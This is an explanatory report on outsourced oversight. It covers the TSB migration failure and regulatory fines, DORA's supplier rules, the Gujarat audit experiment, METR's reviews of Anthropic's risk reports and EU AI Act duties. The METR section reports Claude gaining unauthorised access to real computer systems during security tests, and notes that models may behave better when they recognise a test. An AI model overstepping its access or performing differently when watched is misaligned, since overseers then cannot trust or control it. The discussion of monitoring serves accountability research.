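TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly to save money by moving it to a British version of Sabadell's own banking software. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, agreed to design, build, test and run the new system for TSB's 5.2 million customers.

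SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important services. TSB had no contracts with the 85. SABIS was responsible to TSB for their work, but it had never managed a large group of British subcontractors.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, described the arrangement in two published decisions. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, records an October 2017 warning to the board, in TSB's monthly risk report, that the bank still could not understand the risks it faced through SABIS and its subcontractors.

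Going back to Lloyds's system after the move would be practically impossible. TSB had planned to move in November 2017 but fell behind. Almost a month before it finished its new plan, it announced that it would move in early 2018. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, were already running on the new system and had suffered faults. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

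### A letter instead of a check

On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to commit the bank to leaving Lloyds's system. All but one of the assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

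The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. The directors instead received a 972-page memorandum in which Abarca devoted one paragraph to SABIS. He repeated that SABIS expected to be ready and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

According to the PRA, these assurances were partly "statements of good intention or expectations". Nobody at TSB had obtained proof that SABIS and its subcontractors had finished the necessary work, or checked whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. This supervision needed no special technology. Abarca could have asked for an updated letter that listed the completed tests and their results.

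A second letter might not have been enough, though, because the system failed even after SABIS completed the outstanding tests on 17 April. The more damaging gap was in the testing of the new system's two data centres, which ran at the same time. TSB had planned to test both together, but the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB explains that the bank accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. TSB's technology staff regarded this as a purely technical decision, so they kept no record of it and did not refer it to a senior committee.

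The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Its *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that testing both centres would probably have revealed a fault that later shut customers out of internet and mobile banking.

### The failure and the response

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Their data transferred safely, but the system did not work properly. On the Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Attempted payments failed 59% of the time on internet banking and 48% of the time on the mobile app. Callers waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Another fault let 440 customers see the online data of people whose accounts were linked to theirs.

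TSB did not return to normal business until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

TSB had prepared for a much smaller crisis. It rehearsed only with its own executives and assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days. Its written incident instructions covered only the first 48 hours. The FCA found that TSB had not directly assessed whether SABIS was ready to respond to incidents, although TSB would depend on SABIS to repair the system.

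The PRA thought rehearsals with SABIS and its subcontractors could have exposed these weaknesses. Similarly, if only the vendor of a hospital's triage tool can restore the previous version of the model, the hospital has not tested its plan for a failure until the vendor has taken part in a drill.

### A fine for the bank and a fine for the manager

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, the FCA imposed £29.75 million and the PRA £18.9 million, after a 30% discount for settling. Neither regulator had enforcement powers over SABIS, as Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* points out, so they penalised the bank for managing its supplier badly.

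This is narrower than the liability in *The Muncaster Castle*, where the shipowner had to pay even though it had supervised the work carefully. TSB broke a rule that requires a bank to act with "due skill, care and diligence", so the regulators had to show that TSB itself had fallen short. If TSB had supervised SABIS well and SABIS had still made a mistake, the regulators' case would have been much weaker.

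Sabadell owned both companies, so the fine also cost the supplier's owner money. When a bank buys a system from an independent AI vendor, a fine on the bank costs the vendor nothing unless their contract passes it on.

The PRA then fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023. Since 2016, British banks have had to make a named senior manager responsible for meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules, according to the Bank of England. At TSB, Abarca had this responsibility for the relationship with SABIS, and he had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining the bank. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, but it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The fine was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or about £116,600, reduced by 30% because he settled.

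Personal fines address a weakness in fining companies. Shareholders pay the company's fine, while the manager who failed to ask the right question may lose nothing. The PRA's decision also gives managers little reason to respond to the threat of a personal fine by simply collecting more signed assurances. Abarca already had a signed assurance, but the PRA wrote that people in his position "cannot outsource their responsibilities". It said it was not enough for him to rely on the subcontractors having contracts that met its rules.

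### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets out similar principles in much more detail. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that uses technology suppliers must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. Article 5 makes the firm's board ultimately responsible for managing technology risk and requires its members to keep their own knowledge up to date.

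DORA still lets firms outsource some of the work that supervision requires. Under Article 6, a bank can hire another company to verify its compliance with the rules on managing technology risk. Under Article 19, it can hire one to report its major incidents to the regulator. In both cases, the bank remains fully responsible for the result.

Suppose a supplier updates a bank's payment software and thousands of payments fail. The supplier probably knows the cause first, so it is well placed to write the report. But the bank knows more about what makes an incident major enough to report, such as how many clients it affected and how much money they lost. The supplier also has a motive to play down its own mistake. If its report is late or misleading, the bank is in breach, so a sensible bank would supply the figures and read the report before the supplier submits it. The bank must also tell its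 clients promptly if a major incident affects their financial interests.

Article 30 lists terms that a firm must include in its contracts with technology suppliers. Some apply to every contract, and others only where the service supports a critical or important function.

| Subject | What the contract must provide | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The supplier helps with any incident related to its service, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Every contract |
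| Regulators | The supplier cooperates fully with the firm's regulators | Every contract |
| Performance | Precise targets that let the firm monitor the service and demand corrections | Critical or important functions |
| Warnings | The supplier reports developments that might seriously affect its ability to meet those targets | Critical or important functions |
| Access and audit | The firm, an auditor it appoints and the regulator can inspect the supplier and copy key documents | Critical or important functions |
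| Exit | The supplier continues the service for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere | Critical or important functions |

Agreeing the price of help beforehand stops a supplier from charging whatever it likes during a crisis. The exit term covers situations like TSB's, where the bank had a failing system and no way to revert. Firms must also test their exit plans, and they must test their technology recovery plans at least once a year.

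The term on warnings could easily fail to cover the changes that matter most in an AI system. Many technology contracts measure performance by how often a service is available and how fast it responds. A model update could leave both figures unchanged while making the system reject more good loan applications. The supplier would still have met every target, so it would not have to report the update. To be told about such an update, a bank would have to include accuracy among the targets or require notice of every new version.

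Contract terms also have no effect unless somebody uses them. The PRA said of TSB that a firm's actual oversight "must also live up to the intent of the contract".

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Under DORA, financial regulators can inspect a firm, order it to stop a practice and impose penalties before any customer has lost money. National law must also let them penalise board members and other individuals responsible for a breach. Aviation regulators, too, can act before harm occurs, whereas the courts in *Woodland* and the *Muncaster Castle* ruled only after it had.

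DORA's detailed rules make some breaches easy to prove. For example, a bank breaches DORA as soon as it signs a contract outsourcing a critical function without securing audit rights.

A regulator with the power to act early may not use it in time. The PRA warned TSB at the start of the programme that an operational failure might damage it more than it would damage an established bank. TSB went ahead, and the fines came more than four and a half years after the failure. Fines also don't compensate customers, and TSB's customers received £32.7 million through a separate redress programme. The FCA credited the bank for paying some of it without asking for proof of loss.

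### Applying the rules to AI suppliers

DORA covers digital and data services that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. This is broad enough to include a language model that a bank uses over the internet.

Britain has also chosen to rely mainly on its existing rules. The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change financial services for consumers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found the regulatory framework sound and reported that no firm had argued for changing the system of senior manager accountability. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* notes that the review did not recommend a separate set of AI rules.

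Mills accepted that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend more on outside developers. Regulators and firms still have to work out what a senior manager must do as AI systems become more autonomous. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects clarification on this, and examples of good and poor practice from the FCA later in 2026.

Abarca's case suggests part of the answer. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's AI system to approve small loans, and the model developer releases an update. The vendor writes that it expects the new version to perform at least as well as the old one, but this is only an expectation, like most of what SABIS told TSB. A manager at the bank could get evidence by having staff run last year's applications through both versions.

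Reasonable steps are harder to define once the system makes thousands of decisions a day and people only watch the overall results. Mills calls the human in this arrangement an "observer". No manager could review each loan, so the reasonable steps would probably be to set limits on what the system may approve, choose which results to track and make sure that somebody can stop it.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India makes the firms it regulates responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from outside suppliers. A rule like this settles which firm must answer to the regulator, but it doesn't give that firm any new power over the supplier.

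### When every bank uses the same supplier

Reed and colleagues object that a firm may be liable for things it cannot control. Banks' lack of power over their suppliers makes this objection more serious. If a handful of suppliers serve every bank, a supplier can refuse an audit and the bank has no alternative.

DORA's preamble says that financial firms often struggle to negotiate suitable terms with technology suppliers, and to enforce audit rights even when their contracts include them, but it gives no figures on how often suppliers refuse. Sabadell owned both TSB and its supplier, SABIS, and the main failure was that TSB did not press SABIS for evidence, so that case is not an example of this problem. Fining a bank is a good remedy when the bank fails to ask its supplier for evidence, but a poor one when the supplier refuses.

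Mandatory contract terms make it somewhat easier for banks to get audit rights. If only one bank demands them, it may lose the supplier to a less demanding competitor. When the law requires every bank to demand them, a supplier that refuses gives up the whole EU market for critical financial services. But DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients. A large supplier whose customers share servers could often make that argument and offer a certificate instead.

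DORA's stronger measure is direct supervision of the largest technology suppliers. European regulators can designate a supplier as critical based on how many financial firms depend on it, directly or through subcontracts, how important those firms are and how easily they could replace it. A model developer could therefore qualify even if banks use its model only through other vendors' products.

One of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. One inspection can serve hundreds of banks, whose own regulators tell them about the risks the overseer finds.

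If the supplier withholds documents or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the penalty is at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is about 0.5% of its annual turnover, which a very profitable company might choose to pay.

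The overseer cannot use this penalty to make a supplier follow its recommendations. The supplier can decline and explain why, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is least believable against a supplier that every bank needs, where the problem is greatest, because cutting it off could cause the disruption the regulators want to prevent. They must consider that risk before giving the order.

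Many leading AI developers are based outside the EU, where the overseer can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. Suppliers within a financial group are also exempt from designation, so a company like SABIS would not face direct oversight, and only the bank's own duty would apply.

Britain's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and financial regulators can then oversee its services to the firms they regulate. Mills warned that a fault in one widely used model could spread quickly across many firms, and that no single bank could see or prevent this. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that Mills wants the FCA to ask the government to strengthen its powers under this regime.

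The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the bank's responsibility alone, but it does not justify removing that responsibility. Even a bank that cannot audit its supplier can test the system on its own records, keep a manual alternative ready and avoid using the system for its most important decisions. If the bank could blame the supplier, it would have less reason to take these precautions.

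The smallest firms may be unable to audit a supplier even when the supplier agrees to it. DORA lets a firm with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets delegate its audit rights to an independent third party, but the supplier being audited appoints that third party.

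## Outside monitors: the Gujarat pollution audits and reviews of AI developers

An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much harm this does and tested a fix. They ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

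### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

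Many auditors seemed not to be doing the work, since they charged less than a proper audit cost. Visiting a typical textile factory three times and testing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). A factory that wanted only a favourable report had no reason to pay for real samples, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

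The regulator thought the audit reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

### Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.

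They also sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The staff made unannounced visits and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. If each audit visit had a one-in-five chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits had about an 11% chance of escaping every check.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the colleges' and averaged the differences across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

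To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The ordinary auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). In 29% of cases, an auditor reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was not. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low readings.

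Under the new terms, auditors reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than ordinary auditors did. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new terms. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator, which could have a factory's electricity cut off, kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Better monitoring would probably have reduced pollution much less without a regulator willing to act on it.

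### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The researchers chose the factories at random, so differences between the factories are unlikely to explain the results. Differences between the auditors do not explain them either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and the improvement in honesty remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of terms.

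The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers tested them as a package. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped on its own. But they did not randomise it separately, and auditors might have improved in the second year anyway.

The researchers argue that the changes to the audits depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could still bribe an auditor with a higher fee. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

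The higher fee alone does not explain the improvement well. An auditor who had never taken samples would have earned about 21,000 rupees more but spent about 26,000 more to do the job properly.

The experiment lasted only two years in one state, and roughly three in ten factories in each group filed no audit. It is still strong evidence that outsourced monitoring was weak in Gujarat because of who chose, paid and checked the monitor, and that changing those terms fixed much of the problem. Certificates, limits on repeat work and the threat of decertification had existed for more than a decade without producing honest reports.

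### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have begun asking outsiders to assess how dangerous their models are. One of the best-known assessors is METR, a nonprofit that has worked with several large developers, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks of its models as of mid-July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic chose this rating because it thinks that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would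 probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic engaged METR to review one section of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided other material as well as drafts of the report.

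The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That conclusion could soon stop holding, since the next model may be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have been too reassured.

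Another episode that summer showed how an outside reviewer can improve monitoring without finding a fault itself. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of Claude's activity and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

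### Comparing the terms

METR's October review resembled the ordinary Gujarat audits in some ways and the reformed ones in others.

| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Reformed Gujarat audit | METR's October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the monitor | The factory | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | METR's donors |
| What the monitor could examine | The factory and its emissions, on dates arranged beforehand | The same | Anthropic's internal report |
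| Repeat checks | Almost none | A random 20% of readings | No agreed measurement to repeat |
| Freedom to report | The report went to the regulator, but the factory could hire a more lenient auditor next time | The report went to the regulator, and the factory could not replace the auditor | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |

METR is much more financially independent than the ordinary auditors. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money to survive.

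METR does need Anthropic's permission to look inside the company. A Gujarat auditor who lost one client could look for another among hundreds of factories, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Losing access to one of them would be a serious setback for METR, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges says he thinks METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

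METR's published work is some evidence against this criticism. The October review was unflattering, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already rated the evidence and reasoning in an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But these reviews don't show whether a reviewer with no ties would have been harsher. In Gujarat, the size of the bias became clear only when someone repeated the measurements.

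### More access, less published evidence

The terms changed in the same month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

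METR published two results of this closer access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Under the new terms, Anthropic could not have stopped METR from publishing that disagreement.

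The other was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR saw little in the October review but could publish its whole assessment. In November it saw far more, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but the redactions make the monitor harder to check. One remedy would be to show the redacted evidence to a second reviewer that Anthropic did not choose.

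### Smoke can be measured

A second reviewer would help less in reviews of AI developers than in Gujarat. Two people with the same equipment can measure the smoke from the same chimney, and if their readings are far apart, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. Repeat checks and paying auditors for accuracy both depended on being able to compare readings this way.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If another reviewer had rated the risk from Anthropic's models as high, no measurement could have settled the dispute. Without such a measurement, paying reviewers for accuracy would mean paying them to agree with whoever checked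 their work.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced visits make that harder. A model may similarly behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic says in its report's limitations that this may happen more often than the company believes. Surprise tests would not solve the problem if the model could recognise them from their content.

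Cotra, who works at METR, concludes it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evidence and see which evaluators do good work. This scrutiny could partly replace Gujarat's repeat measurements, though redactions like those in November would weaken it.

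Some parts of AI monitoring can still be measured. An outsider can check what share of a model's activity a company monitors, or plant examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person watching reports it. A second assessor could repeat a test like this and compare results, but it would not show how often the monitors miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant.

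Assessments of the hospital's triage tool can be checked in a similar way to chimney readings, because hospital records usually show whether a patient with chest pain was having a heart attack. An independent doctor could review a random fifth of the monitoring firm's cases, and the hospital could pay the firm partly for accuracy. The doctor and the firm would still sometimes disagree in good faith, because some medical records are too vague to establish what was wrong with the patient.

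The hospital should choose and pay the monitoring firm itself, because the vendor gains from a clean report just as a factory does. While the hospital is the only reader of the reports, it mostly wants the truth, since it may have to compensate patients for errors it misses. If a regulator also reads them and can order the hospital to stop using the tool, the hospital's incentives become more like the factory's. A regulator that relied on such reports would have good reason to assign the monitoring firm itself and to have someone else repeat a sample of the firm's work.

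## The EU AI Act: duties divided between providers and deployers

A hospital that wants its vendor to share logs or announce updates usually has to negotiate for this. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns some safety duties by statute. It places one set on the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and another on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For the triage tool, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. A monitoring firm that only reads the hospital's records has no duties under the Act.

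The duties on monitoring, oversight and incidents apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe. A triage tool could qualify on both grounds.

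| Duty | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan (Article 72) | Monitor the system according to the instructions for use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Article 26) |
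| Incident response | Report serious incidents to the regulator, investigate them and correct the system (Article 73) | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the regulator (Article 26) |

### Monitoring

To carry out its plan, the vendor needs the hospital's records of how ill each patient turned out to be. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires the hospital to inform the vendor "where relevant". Neither that article nor Article 72 lists which data the hospital must send or how often, so the hospital could send nothing for a year and argue that nothing relevant had happened.

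The 2024 Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the vendor's plan, which might have settled the matter. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason was to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. The vendor and the hospital will therefore have to agree on the data themselves.

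The hospital's own monitoring duty depends on what the vendor writes in the instructions for use. If they call for a monthly comparison of the tool's recommendations with later diagnoses, the hospital must make it. If they mention only checking that the software is running, the hospital may have little else to do. (A bank can meet this duty by following the governance rules for its own sector.)

The deployer's duty to keep logs is similarly limited to logs under its control. The triage tool runs on the vendor's servers, so the hospital may control almost none of the tool's logs. A separate article requires the vendor to keep the logs it holds, but Article 26 does not entitle the hospital to a copy.

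Article 26 also makes a deployer responsible for the relevance of the input data it controls. In the chest-pain example, the hospital would have to consider whether its shorter intake form still gave the tool enough information, and the vendor would have to make sure the tool still worked properly with the updated model. Both could do this carefully and still miss the error caused by the two changes together.

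### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the vendor to build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. The vendor can build oversight measures into the software, such as a button that lets the nurse change the urgency level. It can also specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as having a senior nurse review every patient with chest pain whom the tool places at level 4 or 5.

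*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that deployers have no clear duty to carry out the measures the provider specifies, but that reading seems too pessimistic. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions, and Article 26 leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A hospital that ignored the senior-nurse review would have trouble defending itself.

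Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case when they call the deployer's oversight duty light. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. A nurse with ten seconds per patient might have the right training and formal authority, but the hospital would still have to argue that the nurse had the "necessary support".

Deployers would also need evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof. Better proof would be a record that names the reviewer, states what that person may decide and when they must step in, and describes what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

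### Reporting incidents

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hospital cannot reach the vendor after such an incident, it takes on the vendor's reporting duty. Even if no one has been hurt, the hospital must suspend the tool and tell the vendor or distributor and the regulator if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous when staff follow the instructions.

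Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident. The deadline is 15 days after the incident becomes known, or 10 days if someone died. For a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it is two days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

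Under the article, the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose a patient dies, and on 3 March the hospital realises that the tool had given her too low a priority, but it does not tell the vendor until 10 March. If the period starts when the hospital becomes aware, the vendor must report by 13 March and has three days left. If only the vendor's knowledge counts, it has until 20 March. The contract could keep this difference small by requiring the hospital to call the vendor within 24 hours.

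If the triage tool is also a medical device, the vendor instead reports deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device rules, which set the same 15-day and 10-day limits.

In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for comment (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft explains what makes an incident serious, which firms must do what, and how the duty to report fits with other reporting rules.

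The 2026 amendment changed who receives some of the reports. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The AI Office then informs the regulator in the provider's home country. If a Spanish employer used such a system from a provider based in Ireland to screen job applicants, the employer would report discrimination to the Spanish regulator. The provider's report would go to the AI Office and then to the Irish regulator, so someone would have to connect the two reports.

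### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties without meaning to. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital cancels its contract with the vendor and has its IT staff write instructions that make a general-purpose chatbot sort emergency patients, the hospital becomes the provider of a triage system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It must then prepare the technical documents, put the system through the required checks before use, write the monitoring plan and report serious incidents.

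The company that made the chatbot, as the original provider, would normally have to help the new provider. Under the amendment, it must supply enough documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

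This exception gives chatbot makers a good reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, even if they expect some customers to ignore the exclusion. The amendment requires only that the exclusion be clear. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer alone would not stop a general-purpose system from counting as high-risk if the maker's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. A regulator might apply similar reasoning to the duty to help, so that a company could not advertise its chatbot to emergency departments and then rely on one line in its terms to avoid that duty.

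Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. For the triage tool, the vendor and the model developer must specify in that agreement what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the article's list of components by name. It also introduced fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

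The hospital is not a party to that agreement and has no right to see it. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which must be free of charge, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Smaller vendors could point to these terms when a large developer offered worse ones.

### What a contract may change

A contract can move the work of monitoring or incident reporting to another firm, and it can usually move the cost of mistakes too. The provider and the deployer generally remain answerable to the regulator, because the Act assigns the duties to them. If the hospital's monitoring firm misses a serious problem, the regulator will still ask the hospital to explain the failure. Article 26 does not state, as DORA does, that the firm remains fully responsible, but its repeated phrase "deployers shall" probably has the same effect.

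The Act makes one express exception, for a firm that puts its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system. That firm becomes the provider, but a contract can allocate the obligations differently. A hospital chain that sold the tool to other hospitals under its own name could therefore agree with the original vendor that the vendor would keep the provider's duties. The Act has no such exception for a firm that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. The difference makes some sense, since rebranding a tool does not change how it works.

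Firms can also change who the deployer is by changing who does the work. If the hospital hires a company to run its emergency department, and that company decides how to use the triage tool, the company is using it under its own authority and is probably a deployer. Whether the hospital is still a deployer too would depend on how much control it kept, but the Act has no test for this.

### Overseers from outside

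Suppose the hospital pays an agency to supply reviewers who check the tool's recommendations overnight. Article 26 allows this because it requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent people but does not require it to employ them. Article 4 confirms that outsiders may be involved, since it requires providers and deployers to support training in AI for their staff and for others who operate systems "on their behalf".

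The hospital must still give the reviewers the authority to correct mistakes themselves. If a reviewer in another city can see a mistake but needs a busy nurse's permission to correct it, the reviewer is in much the same position as ValuJet's representatives at SabreTech, who could only ask someone to move the oxygen generators.

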